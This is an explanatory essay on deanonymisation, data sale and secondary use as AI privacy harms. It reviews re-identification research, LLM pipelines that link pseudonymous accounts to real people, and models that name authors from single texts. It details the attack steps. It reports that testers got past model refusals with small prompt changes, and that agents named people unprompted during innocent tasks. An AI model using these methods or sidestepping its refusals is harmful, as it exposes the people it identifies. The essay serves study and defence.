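# Deanonymisation, unauthorised sale and secondary use of personal data as AI privacy harms

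## What anonymity, sale and secondary use mean

Most people hand over personal data for a reason they understand, such as getting medical treatment, using a dating site or asking a chatbot a question. Three privacy harms can follow. Deanonymisation, or re-identification, means linking unnamed data to the real person it concerns. Unauthorised sale means passing on user data for money or something else of value without valid permission from the people concerned. Secondary use means using personal data, without the person's consent, for a purpose other than the one for which it was collected. All three predate modern AI, but AI has made it much easier to work out who an unnamed person is and has given companies and governments new reasons to sell or reuse data.

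Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has just been diagnosed with multiple sclerosis. She wants to know whether she can keep working, so she mentions that she is 41, that she teaches at a primary school, and which town she lives in. Besides answering her, the company can use the conversation in several ways. It can remove her name and publish the conversation for researchers, but a reader who knows the town may work out who she is. It can sell the conversation, or one line drawn from it, to a data broker, a company that collects personal data from many sources and sells it. It can use the conversation to train its next model. Its advertising system can also use her message, without needing her name, to show her a drug advertisement while she is still reading the answer.

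### Why removing names is not enough

A direct identifier, such as a full name, email address or account handle, is enough by itself to identify a person. De-identified data are records with their direct identifiers removed. If the publisher replaces each name with a lasting username or code, the data are pseudonymous, and a reader can collect everything that appears under the same username or code.

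Neither of these is anonymous in the sense used by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) reserves the word "anonymous" for data that nobody can link or manipulate to confidently identify the person concerned, and shows that ordinary health records easily fall short of that definition. At the time, 44 American states had laws requiring the collection of hospital data. The records often included the patient's ZIP code (the American postcode), birth date, sex and ethnicity, but no name or address. Sweeney bought the voter registration list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex, so anyone holding both files could match them on the columns they shared and put names to diagnoses. Sweeney had found the medical information of William Weld, a former governor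 of Massachusetts, this way, according to *How unique am I?*, a page on AboutMyInfo, Sweeney's own project.

The match works because there are far more possible combinations of ZIP code, sex and birth date than people. In Cambridge, five ZIP codes, two sexes and 365 birthdays in each of 100 years gave 365,000 possible combinations for 54,805 voters, or nearly seven per voter. Most combinations belonged to nobody, and many of the rest belonged to exactly one person.

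To see how far this held for the whole country, Sweeney used 1990 census tables that give the number of people in each age band in each ZIP code. ZIP code, sex and full date of birth were likely to single out 87% of the population, or 216 million of 248 million people. With the town or city in place of the ZIP code, the figure fell to 53%, and with the county, to 18%. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise on the 2000 census and got 63% for ZIP code, sex and full date of birth. Both estimates cover most Americans, but the gap is big enough that the better-known 87% ought to be quoted with the 63%.

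Neither figure measures how often people are successfully identified. A person with a unique combination of attributes can be singled out, but identifying them also requires a second list that includes their name. A voter roll, for example, cannot identify someone who is not registered to vote.

Sweeney also showed that a combination of facts can identify someone even if no single fact is unusual. One of the paper's tables lists twelve patients, six black and six white, seven men and five women, but only one white woman. In another example, the ZIP code 60602 in Chicago consisted mainly of a retirement community, so a record of a man in his thirties or forties there matched fewer than a dozen people. Sweeney calls such a combination a quasi-identifier, meaning a set of facts, often harmless individually, that together point to one person or very few. Researchers later showed that non-demographic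 facts, such as Netflix subscribers' film ratings, can also identify people.

The teacher's conversation includes an age, an occupation, a town and a recent diagnosis. In a small town, that may well be enough to identify her, even without a date of birth. People like her have mostly been protected by practical obscurity, the privacy that exists because finding and combining scattered public facts takes too much effort. Somebody would have had to read her conversation, care about it, and spend an evening searching staff pages and local news. Software that can do the reading and searching removes most of that effort.

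The Future of Privacy Forum defended de-identification in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, which called Sweeney's work important but denied that it was an indictment of de-identification as such. This defence has some merit, because the files in the well-known attacks kept full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes, and Sweeney's figures show the risk falling steeply when location is given only by county. A careful publisher can make such details less precise in a spreadsheet, but it is much less clear how to do so in a conversation, where the identifying details sit in the middle of sentences and are often what the person was asking about.

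### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well an identification method works. Precision is the share of its guesses that are correct. Recall is the share of identifiable people it correctly identifies. Suppose a company releases 100 conversations without names, and the writers of 50 of them could in principle be found. A program offers a name for 20 and gets 18 right. Its precision is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and its recall is 18 out of 50, or 36%.

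Sweeney's team later tried to identify volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, which publishes their DNA profiles without names unless the volunteer adds one. The team looked at 1,130 profiles. According to *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013), about 579 of these volunteers had given their ZIP code, date of birth and sex. The team put names to 241 of those, and the project confirmed that 97% of the names were right (the precision), counting nicknames and variants of first names. Recall was roughly 40%, or about 234 correct names out of 579. It falls to roughly 21% if the count includes the volunteers who had withheld the three facts. AboutMyInfo gives a range of 84 to 97% for the accuracy of the names, so 97% is the top of that range.

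Low recall reassures a publisher because most people in the file stay unnamed, but it does not protect those the method did identify. Low precision harms people who were never in the file, such as a different teacher in another town who is wrongly linked to a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis. The person running the method can usually raise precision by guessing only when the match looks strong, which lowers recall.

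### What counts as a sale

The simplest case of unauthorised sale is a company selling a file of personal data for money. Much data also leaves through trackers, which are pieces of third-party code in a website or app that report users' activity to an analytics or advertising company. The definition of unauthorised sale includes "other value" because the site's owner may receive useful statistics or better-targeted advertising instead of payment. A tracker can disclose sensitive information without sending the conversation itself, for example by reporting that a browser opened a page titled "living with multiple sclerosis".

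*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2025) classified 202 AI privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024. The cases of sale involved chatbot conversations, students' academic work and web browser data. One chatbot's privacy notice said conversations would never go to advertisers, but the company shared and sold behavioural data to them. Hadan and colleagues don't think AI directly caused any of these sales, but suggest that AI services collect so much data that it becomes tempting to sell. That seems right, and it would apply to chatbots more than to almost any earlier product.

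Sale and deanonymisation also reinforce each other. A seller can truthfully say that it removed the names, but a broker with enough other files can restore them.

### Reuse for training and reuse for running

Purpose limitation, the data-protection rule against secondary use, bars a holder that collected data for one purpose from using it for an incompatible one. King and Meinhardt (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, trace the rule to the Fair Information Practices, a code for record-keepers proposed in the United States in the early 1970s. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expanded the code into eight principles in 1980. King and Meinhardt argue that purpose limitation already limits how freely companies can train new AI systems on data taken from another context, though they expect the effect on AI development to be modest. Courts have yet to settle how far the rule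 reaches.

Secondary use, which the research literature defines as reuse without consent, can still be lawful under European law. Consent is only one of six grounds on which a company may process personal data, and King and Meinhardt describe another, the company's "legitimate interest", as the one with the greatest latitude.

A company can reuse the teacher's message in two different ways. Secondary use for training means using it to build or improve a model. The text slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the model is then used for everybody. Secondary use for running AI functions means feeding the message to an existing system to produce a score, a match, an advertisement or some other output about her.

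| | Reuse for training | Reuse for running AI functions |
|---|---|---|
| What is kept | The changed weights, and usually a copy of the text in the training set | The message or a profile drawn from it, plus the output; the model itself need not change |
| When the harm falls | Later, perhaps never: when the model repeats the text or somebody uses the new ability | At once, and again for as long as the profile lasts |
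| On whom | The writer, if her text comes back out; otherwise strangers on whom the model is used | Mostly the writer, and anyone who shares her screen or household |
| Can it be undone | With difficulty: deleting the text leaves the model as it was | In part: the company can delete the profile, but not a decision already taken or an advertisement already seen |

A model can reveal personal data it was trained on. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the chatbot Lee Luda, which was trained on real conversations and revealed names, nicknames and home addresses from them. Removing material from a trained model is hard. In five of the incidents that Hadan and colleagues studied, developers tried to delete false information or correct a model's bad behaviour, but the problem later returned. Regulators can issue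 a model deletion order, which requires a company to destroy both the wrongly obtained data and the models it built from them. Developers can also build new models on one trained with personal data. *Privacy in the Age of AI*, in Communications of the ACM, asks when Reddit users agreed to have their posts train GPT-4, and then asks about the models that other developers have built on GPT-4, some of them for mental health care.

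With running uses, the harm often comes from what the system infers. The teacher never wrote that she might leave her job within five years, but a system could estimate the chance from what she did write, and an insurer or an employer might want that estimate. *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that recent American proposals still treat privacy harm as coming from identifiable pieces of information, which a user can access, correct or delete. A model's ability to make sensitive guesses isn't a piece of information in that sense. This seems to me the harder problem for the law, because there is nothing obvious for a user to delete.

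The columns sometimes overlap. Whether the teacher clicks on the drug advertisement is useful data, and the company may well train its advertising model on it.

### How researchers have classified and counted these harms

Most of this vocabulary comes from the American law professor Daniel Solove. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, Solove (2006) set out to replace a single definition of privacy with a list of the concrete problems people call by that name, in four groups: collecting information, processing it, disseminating it, and invading people's lives. Identification and secondary use both belong to processing, along with aggregation (combining data to learn more than any piece shows), insecurity, and exclusion (failing to give people notice of and control over how others use their data). Sale has no heading of its own, and depending on the facts it would be disclosure or breach of confidentiality.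 A one-page chart of the scheme, also titled *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, defines breach of confidentiality as breaking a promise to keep someone's information confidential.

Solove uses a list because he thinks privacy problems, like the games in Wittgenstein's example, resemble one another in overlapping ways but share no common core. The legal scholars María Angel and Ryan Calo object that a list without a boundary can't determine what counts as a privacy problem, and that labelling a harm "privacy" can obscure the value at stake and may lead a sceptical court to discount it. Solove (2026) replies in *Against Privacy Essentialism* that narrow definitions do more damage, because courts and compliance officers overlook whatever doesn't fit. Angel and Calo have a point about the sale of the teacher's conversation, since one could describe it perfectly well as a broken promise. Solove has the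 stronger argument about the advertisement, because a definition of privacy as secrecy would miss a case where no person has learned her secret and nobody has published anything.

Lee and colleagues used Solove's scheme as a baseline for studying how AI changes privacy risks. They started from 1,049 cases in the AIAAIC repository, a crowdsourced database of AI incidents and controversies. They read the 364 cases tagged as privacy issues and kept 310, dropping those that involved no AI or no real privacy risk to users. As a check, they read 69 randomly chosen untagged cases and found 11 more. They judged that AI had created or worsened the risk in 298 of the resulting 321 cases, about 93%, and left it unchanged in the rest. A high share was likely in a database of AI controversies, so the counts for particular risks are more informative.

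They found identification in 124 incidents. In 73 of these, AI made it possible to identify people in physical places such as shops and classrooms. In 24 it added speed, in 20 scale, and in 7 the ability to work from poor data, such as a partly covered face. Nearly all their examples involve face recognition, and hardly any involve a stranger tracing someone through her own words, as might happen to the teacher.

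Secondary use came up in 39 incidents. In 22 of them, a company used personal data it already held to build new capabilities, as when photographs from the dating site OkCupid went into a service that guesses age, sex and race. In 11, developers used a public dataset for something other than its original purpose. In the remaining 6, AI made no difference to the risk. For example, police used location data from Luca, a German COVID-19 contact-tracing app, to look for witnesses to a possible crime.

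Lee and colleagues say that secondary use in AI is "mostly associated with data practices for training data". Their own cases suggest that deployed systems also make secondary use of data, but these cases are classified under other headings. They list Google's messaging app Allo, which processed users' chats to personalise its service, under insecurity, a start-up that scanned thousands of social media posts to rate babysitters under aggregation, and a homestay company's covert "trustworthiness" algorithm under exclusion. Each label is defensible, but readers cannot tell from the study how often an organisation feeds data from one setting to a working AI system in another.

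Hadan and colleagues, who worked from the same repository, gave running uses their own category and got a different result. They counted 32 incidents of reuse for AI functions, such as a government agency that quietly tested analytics software on real citizens' data, and 28 of reuse for training. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different years and Hadan and colleagues also included cases tagged as ethical issues. Victims and the general public were the main source of disclosures about reuse in training, while journalists, regulators and researchers were the main source for reuse in AI functions. That is probably because anyone can see a change to the terms of service, but not a score computed on a server.

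Hadan and colleagues' figures for the other harms need more care. They group deanonymisation with stalking and harassment in a category of nine incidents, although its written definition covers only re-identification. Seven of the nine also involved faked imagery, which they describe as students making nude pictures of classmates and school staff, whose identities were already known. That may leave as few as two re-identifications. In one, a man ran screenshots from adult films through a face-recognition site to find the performers' names. Unauthorised sale has three incidents. Both counts include only incidents that became public, and AI developers, the organisations that adopt AI and the owners of large databases together disclosed just 13 of the 202 incidents. Users have almost no way of noticing that a company has sold their conversations, so the three incidents are better read as a count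 of the sales that were discovered.

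## Linking pseudonymous accounts to real names

Incident databases record very few cases of a stranger identifying someone from their writing, so experiments are a better guide to how easy this has become. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiments so far. The researchers, mostly at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, used large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) to link pseudonymous accounts on discussion sites to named people, or to other accounts of the same person. Their method adapts a 2008 attack on film ratings.

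### The Netflix ratings attack

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered a million dollars for a better way to recommend films. To help contestants, it published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers. Each entry listed a subscriber's code number, a film, a score from one to five and a date. Netflix said that even a subscriber who knew all her own ratings probably couldn't reliably identify her records, because the company had released only a sample and altered some of the data.

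Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, showed that even a colleague who had chatted with a subscriber about films could probably find her record in a file of film ratings. The colleague might remember a few titles, roughly what she thought of them and roughly when she saw them. A program scores every record in the file against these clues. A film adds to a record's score if its rating and date are close to what the colleague remembers, and it adds more if few people have rated it. The weight is 1/log *n*, where *n* is the number of subscribers who rated the film, so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000.

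The program then checks whether the best record stands out. It divides the gap between the highest and second-highest scores by the standard deviation of all the scores. If the result, which Narayanan and Shmatikov call the eccentricity, is below 1.5, the program reports no match.

A few ratings can identify a Netflix subscriber because people's tastes hardly overlap once a catalogue runs to thousands of titles. Most subscribers' records did not closely resemble any other in the file. Eight ratings, of which two could be wrong, with dates accurate to within two weeks, were enough to single out 99% of the records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days singled out 68%. Without dates, the program could still find 84% if the attacker was right about six films out of eight and all of them were outside the 500 most rated. Netflix's alterations to the data made little difference.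 Two acquaintances of the researchers supplied their real rating histories, and the published versions differed in 1 of 306 ratings and 5 of 229.

Narayanan and Shmatikov's trial on strangers was much smaller. It covered a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films publicly, because they wanted to respect the site's terms. They found two of these users in the Netflix file, with eccentricities of 28 and 15, while nearly everyone else scored 2 or less. This proves the attack is possible but doesn't show how many IMDb users it would identify. For one of the two, the Netflix record showed strong opinions about political documentaries, films about Jesus and films with gay themes, none of which he had revealed on IMDb.

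Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that the release should be judged by whether it compromises anyone at all, even though many subscribers wouldn't mind strangers knowing what they watch. They also point out that once someone can connect a subscriber's film history to her name, she can never safely discuss those films under a new username, because the discussion would reveal who she is.

The attack needed structured data, though. Netflix and IMDb both recorded each opinion with a title, score and date. Forum comments lack this structure, so practical obscurity continued to protect most pseudonymous writers for years.

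The matching itself no longer takes much expertise. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix attack with AI agents, which are models that can write and run programs and work through a task in several steps. They gave the agents plain-language instructions, a pool of 1,000 subscribers and a few deliberately blurred clues about one of them. With only two films known, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 did so 53.3% of the time, though Claude's results varied a lot between samples. The 2008 method succeeded 56.0% of the time, or 60.2% when it allowed looser dates. With four or more films known, the agents and the 2008 method all did well.

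### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

Lermen and colleagues kept the outline of the 2008 attack but used language models in each part. Given a profile of one person and a large set of candidate accounts, their program must return the account that belongs to the same person, or abstain if none seems to. The team describes the program's steps but has withheld the code, the data and the details of a separate web-searching agent.

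The first step is to extract the micro-data from everything an account has posted. A model drops the comments that reveal nothing about the writer and produces a short description from the rest. For Reddit, the description lists traits likely to stay true for years. The paper's made-up example is a children's nurse in a small Canadian city who keeps pythons, brews mead, plays roller derby and has coeliac disease. Together the traits form a quasi-identifier, and nobody has to choose in advance which facts go into it. A private fact can also help identify someone, as the nurse's illness does here.

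The program then searches for matches by turning each description into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and retrieving the candidates whose numbers are closest. This takes little enough computation to run over tens of thousands of accounts, but it isn't precise. In one Reddit test, the right account came first only about 60% of the time, though it was among the top 15 about 80% of the time. Embeddings therefore make a decent shortlist, but later steps can't recover an account left off it.

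In the reasoning step, a language model compares the people on the shortlist and picks the most likely match, or nobody. In two of the three tests, a stronger model then checks the chosen pair. This keeps costs down because the expensive model handles one pair per person instead of a hundred. Another made-up example shows why the reasoning step helps. A user gives a film 7 out of 10 and praises one actor in a rooftop fight. One candidate gave the film 8 and another gave it 6, so the ratings don't favour either. But the candidate who gave it 6 also mentions the actor and the rooftop scene, so the model picks that one.

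The final step is calibration, in which the attacker gives each guess a confidence score and discards those below a cut-off. This raises precision but lowers recall. The simplest way to get a score is to ask the model for a number. The team's alternative is a tournament, in which a model repeatedly judges which of two proposed matches is more plausible, and each match earns a chess-style rating over 15 rounds. A tournament needs a large batch of targets, so it is more useful for mass surveillance than for a stalker with one victim. On the film data, the tournament did worse than asking for a number.

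A model's stated confidence can help an attacker pick out its correct identifications. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people and asked search-equipped models to identify the people behind them. For the six best set-ups, keeping only the answers that the model had marked as high or very high confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. But answers that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marked "high" were right only 44% of the time, so an attacker would have to learn how far to trust each model's ratings.

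### How many people the method found

To test deanonymisation, researchers need to know the correct matches, which they can't get from people who are really anonymous. Lermen and colleagues used two substitutes. They took accounts that people had openly linked and removed the links, and they split single accounts in two and tried to match the halves.

The team first tested the web-searching agent, which had the open internet to search and no fixed list of candidates. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn page in their public profile. A model summarised each person's posts, removing names, web addresses, account handles and the names of projects they had founded, but keeping employers, universities, cities and hobbies. From these summaries, the agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users, a recall of 67%. It gave 25 wrong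 names, for a precision of 90%, and abstained on nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars, and the team says the same work could take a human investigator hours.

Results on Reddit were more mixed. Among 25 academics, the agent got 13 right and 5 wrong. Among 36 people who had asked for help with their CVs on a software careers forum, it got 1 wrong and only 9 right, probably because many of them wrote mostly about generic software topics once the team had removed identifying details. The samples are small, and the agent depends on a commercial search engine that outsiders cannot inspect. The agent also named several scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had published without names.

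The four-step method allowed larger tests. In the main one, the team searched in the opposite direction, from a known person to a pseudonymous account, as an employer with an applicant's CV might do to find out what she says anonymously. They tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. For comparison, they adapted the Netflix attack, describing each person by 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as programming languages, employers and cities, and giving rarer attributes more weight.

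At 99% precision, the Netflix-style method correctly identified one person out of 987 (0.1% recall). Search by embeddings alone identified about 43 (4.4%), and adding the reasoning step raised this to about 445 (45.1%). The team built the Netflix-style version itself, and a specialist might have got better results from it, but a 400-fold improvement is very unlikely.

The 45.1% recall is less certain than it looks. At 99% precision, 445 right answers leave room for only about four wrong ones, so a few errors either way can move the cut-off and therefore the recall. In the team's separate analysis of pool size, recall on the same 89,000 accounts at the same precision was 33.0%. The two analyses agree to within a percentage point at 90% precision, so it is safer to say that the method finds between a third and a half of these people at 99% precision.

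| Test | Accounts searched | Netflix-style method, 99% precision | Language models, 90% precision | Language models, 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 89,000 | 0.1% | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Film fans across Reddit communities | 9,781 | 0% | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Older and newer halves of one Reddit history | 10,000 | 0.2% | 67.3% | 38.4% |

(All percentages are recall.)

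The film test came closest to the original attack. The team took 9,781 people who in 2024 had posted both in Reddit's largest film community and in at least one of five smaller ones, and tried to match the two sets of posts using only opinions about films, without details such as job or city. Overall recall was low, but it rose sharply with the number of films a person had mentioned in both places. At 90% precision, the method matched 3.1% of people with one such film, 8.4% with two to four, 23.2% with five to nine, and 48.1% with ten or more. The last group had only 241 people, so its true figure could be several points higher or lower.

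For the third test, the team chose Reddit users with at least three years of activity and at least 200 comments. They split each history in two and removed a year from the middle, so that the halves couldn't be matched through shared news events or a passing crisis. Then they tried to match 5,000 older halves to 10,000 newer ones, half of which were decoys. The test resembles the common precaution of abandoning one account and starting another. At 99% precision, search alone had a recall of 16.0%. Letting a model choose from the shortlist raised that to 20.3%, and the tournament raised it to 38.4%. The Netflix-style version, which compared the communities each account had posted in, matched almost nobody.

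Real platforms have far more than 89,000 users, so the team also measured how recall changes as the pool grows. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates, 63.2% with 10,000 and 55.2% with 89,000. A straight line through their measurements loses just under nine percentage points each time the pool grows tenfold. Extending that line to 100 million candidates gives 27%, but that pool is more than a thousand times larger than any the team tested, and they urge similar caution about the projection they made for Reddit. The trend could easily change at that scale. The method checks a shortlist of 100 accounts whatever the pool size, so in a pool of 100 million the right account would more often be missing from the list, unless the attacker paid for a longer one.

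### When most searches have no right answer

All 987 people in the LinkedIn test had a Hacker News account. A real attacker seldom knows that a target has one, since most people on LinkedIn have presumably never posted on Hacker News. Precision depends heavily on the share of targets who have an account, because any match for someone without one is wrong.

At the published 45.1% recall and 99% precision, 10,000 searches would give 4,510 correct matches and about 46 wrong ones, so about 0.46% of searches would end in a wrong match. If this rate stayed the same for people who have no account, 10,000 searches for them would also produce about 46 wrong matches.

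| Searches with a true match | Right matches per 10,000 searches | Wrong matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 4,510 | 46 | 99% |
| One in ten | 451 | 46 | 91% |
| One in a hundred | 45 | 46 | 50% |

In the last row, half of the method's matches are wrong, and the attacker can't tell which ones. An employer who screened applicants this way could reject someone because of a stranger's opinions.

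The assumption could be wrong in either direction. If the right account isn't in the pool, the model may choose a similar account that it would otherwise have rejected, or it may abstain more often because nothing fits well. Only searches for people who aren't in the pool can show which happens. Narayanan and Shmatikov had the same problem, because seven in eight Netflix subscribers weren't in the published file. They deleted the target's record and reran the program, which usually reported correctly that the target was missing.

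Lermen and colleagues ran a similar check on the split Reddit histories by adding 5,000 older halves with no partner in the pool. They calculate precision with this formula:

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + *πW* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

Here *π* is the share of searches that have a true match, and *R* is recall. *W* is the share of searches with a true match that return the wrong account, and *F* is the share of searches without one that return any account. The team could measure *R*, *W* and *F* once and then calculate precision for any *π*. They report that even if only one search in 10,000 has a true match, at 90% precision the method without its tournament finds at least 9% of the people who have a match.

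That is a surprising result, and the data can't really support it. For 90% precision at 9% recall when matches are this rare, the method could guess wrongly on no more than about one in a million searches that have no match. The team ran 5,000 such searches, so the reported figure means that the method guessed on none of them at this cut-off. A true rate of one wrong guess in 5,000 would quite often produce none in a single run, but precision would then be about 4%. The paper does acknowledge that its estimates vary a lot when matches are rare.

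The result is more convincing in less extreme cases. With one true match in a hundred and the same one-in-5,000 error rate, precision would be about 82%, compared with 50% in the table. An attacker can reach that precision by raising the cut-off, which reduces the share of findable people identified from 45% to 9%. The method can therefore still work despite the base rates, but an attacker who wants reliable answers has to leave most people unidentified.

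An attacker can also choose targets who are known to have an account, such as a colleague who has mentioned posting on Hacker News. Uncertainty about whether a match exists is less of a problem for the web-searching agent, which starts from a pseudonymous account that must belong to a real person. The agent still depends on that person having left enough public information to be identified.

### People who had never hidden

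CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* includes the caveat that the people in these tests weren't guarding their privacy. Unlike a whistleblower, someone who puts a LinkedIn link on a forum profile has no reason to be vague about her employer elsewhere on the forum. For ethical reasons, the team did not try to unmask truly pseudonymous users on Hacker News or Reddit.

The paper acknowledges that its recall figures are probably too high for such people. It argues that the rate of wrong guesses should stay the same, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an average profile than about a test one. That may be right, but precision could still be lower. If the method finds only a tenth as many careful people, 4.5% instead of 45.1%, and still guesses wrongly in 0.46% of searches, its precision is about 91%, even if every one of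 those people has an account in the pool.

They also argue that the method worked in several quite different settings. The split Reddit histories support this, because the team chose those users for how much they wrote and did not require them to have linked their accounts to anything. But both halves of each history came from one account, whose owner was making no effort to keep them apart. The paper does not test the case of a person who writes about work on a public account and illness on a secret one. The low recall for people who shared one film, and for users of the careers forum, suggests that sharing few specific details still gives some protection.

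The models may also have remembered the answers, since Hacker News and Reddit are probably in most models' training data and the original profiles included the links that the team later removed. The team replies that letting the model reason for longer raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1% in the LinkedIn test, which memory alone wouldn't explain, and that if memory helps, it helps real attackers too. The second reply is weaker, because a model can't remember a link that a person never published, so any success that came from remembering links would overstate the danger to her. Memory can help considerably in identifying people who have public pages. Wen and Li found that three models with no web access could name the subjects of 15% to 28% of their interviews.

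The objection lowers the estimates for people who take precautions but changes them little for everyone else. Most people who post under a username, unlike whistleblowers, have relied on nobody bothering to look. Daniel Paleka, a co-author of the paper, told CyberScoop that if your safety depends on nobody spending hours or days identifying you, "this security model is now broken". He said models can now scan someone's posts for signs of nationality, location or employer in seconds and for pennies, and that insurers and background-check companies would be keen customers.

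CyberScoop also reports that Grok, xAI's chatbot, revealed the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had been trying to keep her name private and had used a stage name since 2012. The article doesn't explain how Grok got them, so the case isn't evidence for or against the method tested here.

### Limits on access and refusals by models

These attacks make an old kind of investigation easier, so most of the proposed defences try to make it harder again. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how quickly outside programs can request user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a plain-language post about the research, Lermen calls restricting access the most effective short-term measure.

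Such a limit would hinder anyone trying to build a pool of 89,000 accounts. It would do much less against the web-searching agent, whose user needs only one account's posts and can read them like any other visitor. It also could not recall posts that have already been copied elsewhere. The team's own split Reddit histories came from comment archives that were publicly available for download. A platform could hide its posts from outsiders, but the team notes that the text that gives people away is also what makes these communities worth having. Narayanan and Shmatikov encountered a similar problem with the Netflix ratings. Altering the ratings enough to protect subscribers would have made them unsuitable for designing recommendation systems, which was why they were published.

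AI companies could train their models to refuse, or watch for customers who seem to be unmasking people. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about both, because the method breaks down into summarising a profile, computing embeddings and ranking candidates, each of which looks like ordinary use. Lermen reports that agents sometimes refused during the tests, but that small changes to the instructions were enough to get past the refusals.

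There is also evidence that models identify people without being asked. Ko and colleagues tested agents by giving them two related sources, one with the names removed, and an innocent-sounding analysis task. Claude 4.5 connected the sources and named the right person in 16 of 20 cases. A filter that checks for bad intentions would not have flagged these requests. Instructing the agents to protect privacy suppressed this behaviour but made them worse at the task.

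Wen and Li tested a similar instruction on 143 of their synthetic interviews. They asked twelve model set-ups to identify the speaker while a standing instruction told them not to identify anyone. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a bigger drop than any method of editing the interviews produced. Two set-ups named nobody correctly, but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick became slightly more accurate than it was without the instruction.

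Withholding the name didn't always protect the person much either. In 37% of the responses that withheld it, the model had already come across the name in its search results. In 58%, the answer still described the person in detail, including occupation, institution and field of research, which a reader could put into a search engine. A company that checks only its models' final answers would record these cases as successes.

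None of this constrains someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy and run privately. The user can remove the training that makes the model refuse requests, and no company sees how it is used. Open-weight models were once noticeably worse at this sort of work, but in Wen and Li's tests two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the five best set-ups, which each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the 822 speakers.

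Lermen suggests that people who post online ask whether a team of clever investigators could identify them from what they have written and, if so, assume that an AI agent could too. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told CyberScoop that keeping one account for a long time makes matching easier, but that ordinary users shouldn't have to become experts in evading a determined adversary. Changing accounts now and then would shorten the record, but it wouldn't be enough by itself for somebody who keeps writing about the same town, job and hobbies. The split-history test imitated this situation, with a year's gap between the two parts of each history, and the method rejoined two thirds of the histories at 90% precision.

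## Naming the author of a single unsigned text

Matching accounts requires a pool of candidates or a search engine, but a newer attack needs neither. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished political column into Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7, and the model named her. She had logged out and was using incognito mode, according to SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026). Piper reports in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that the model also identified her from text she had written in high school and text in genres she had never published in.

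Piper writes for a living, so it wasn't clear how many other people a model could name this way. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked five models the same question about 18,677 texts.

### One text and one prompt

The prompt asks a model to name the author of a text as precisely as it can, and to give its best answer even when unsure. The model returns a name, the features of the text that point to it, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It has no web access, tools, list of candidates or writing samples, so it can use only what it learned in training.

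The researchers sent nearly all the texts through programming interfaces (APIs) because a chat product may show the model who is logged in. In an early run, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code quoted the account owner's email address while attributing a text the owner had written.

A model that had read a text with its author's name attached could remember the answer. To prevent this, the team collected four sets of texts that appeared online after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The other two sets are peer reviews, which are experts' assessments of papers submitted to a journal or conference. Reviewers often work anonymously so that they can criticise freely, and nobody had made these reviewers' names public. The larger set holds 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. Hal Daumé III, a co-author who had helped run the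 conference, had an ethics board's approval to study these reviews and ran the tests alone, so the rest of the team never saw them.

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Reviews given by six researchers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
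| Signed reviews from 47 journals | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| New papers on language processing | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

(Share of answers that name the right author. For papers, any co-author counts. For Reddit, the model must give the username.)

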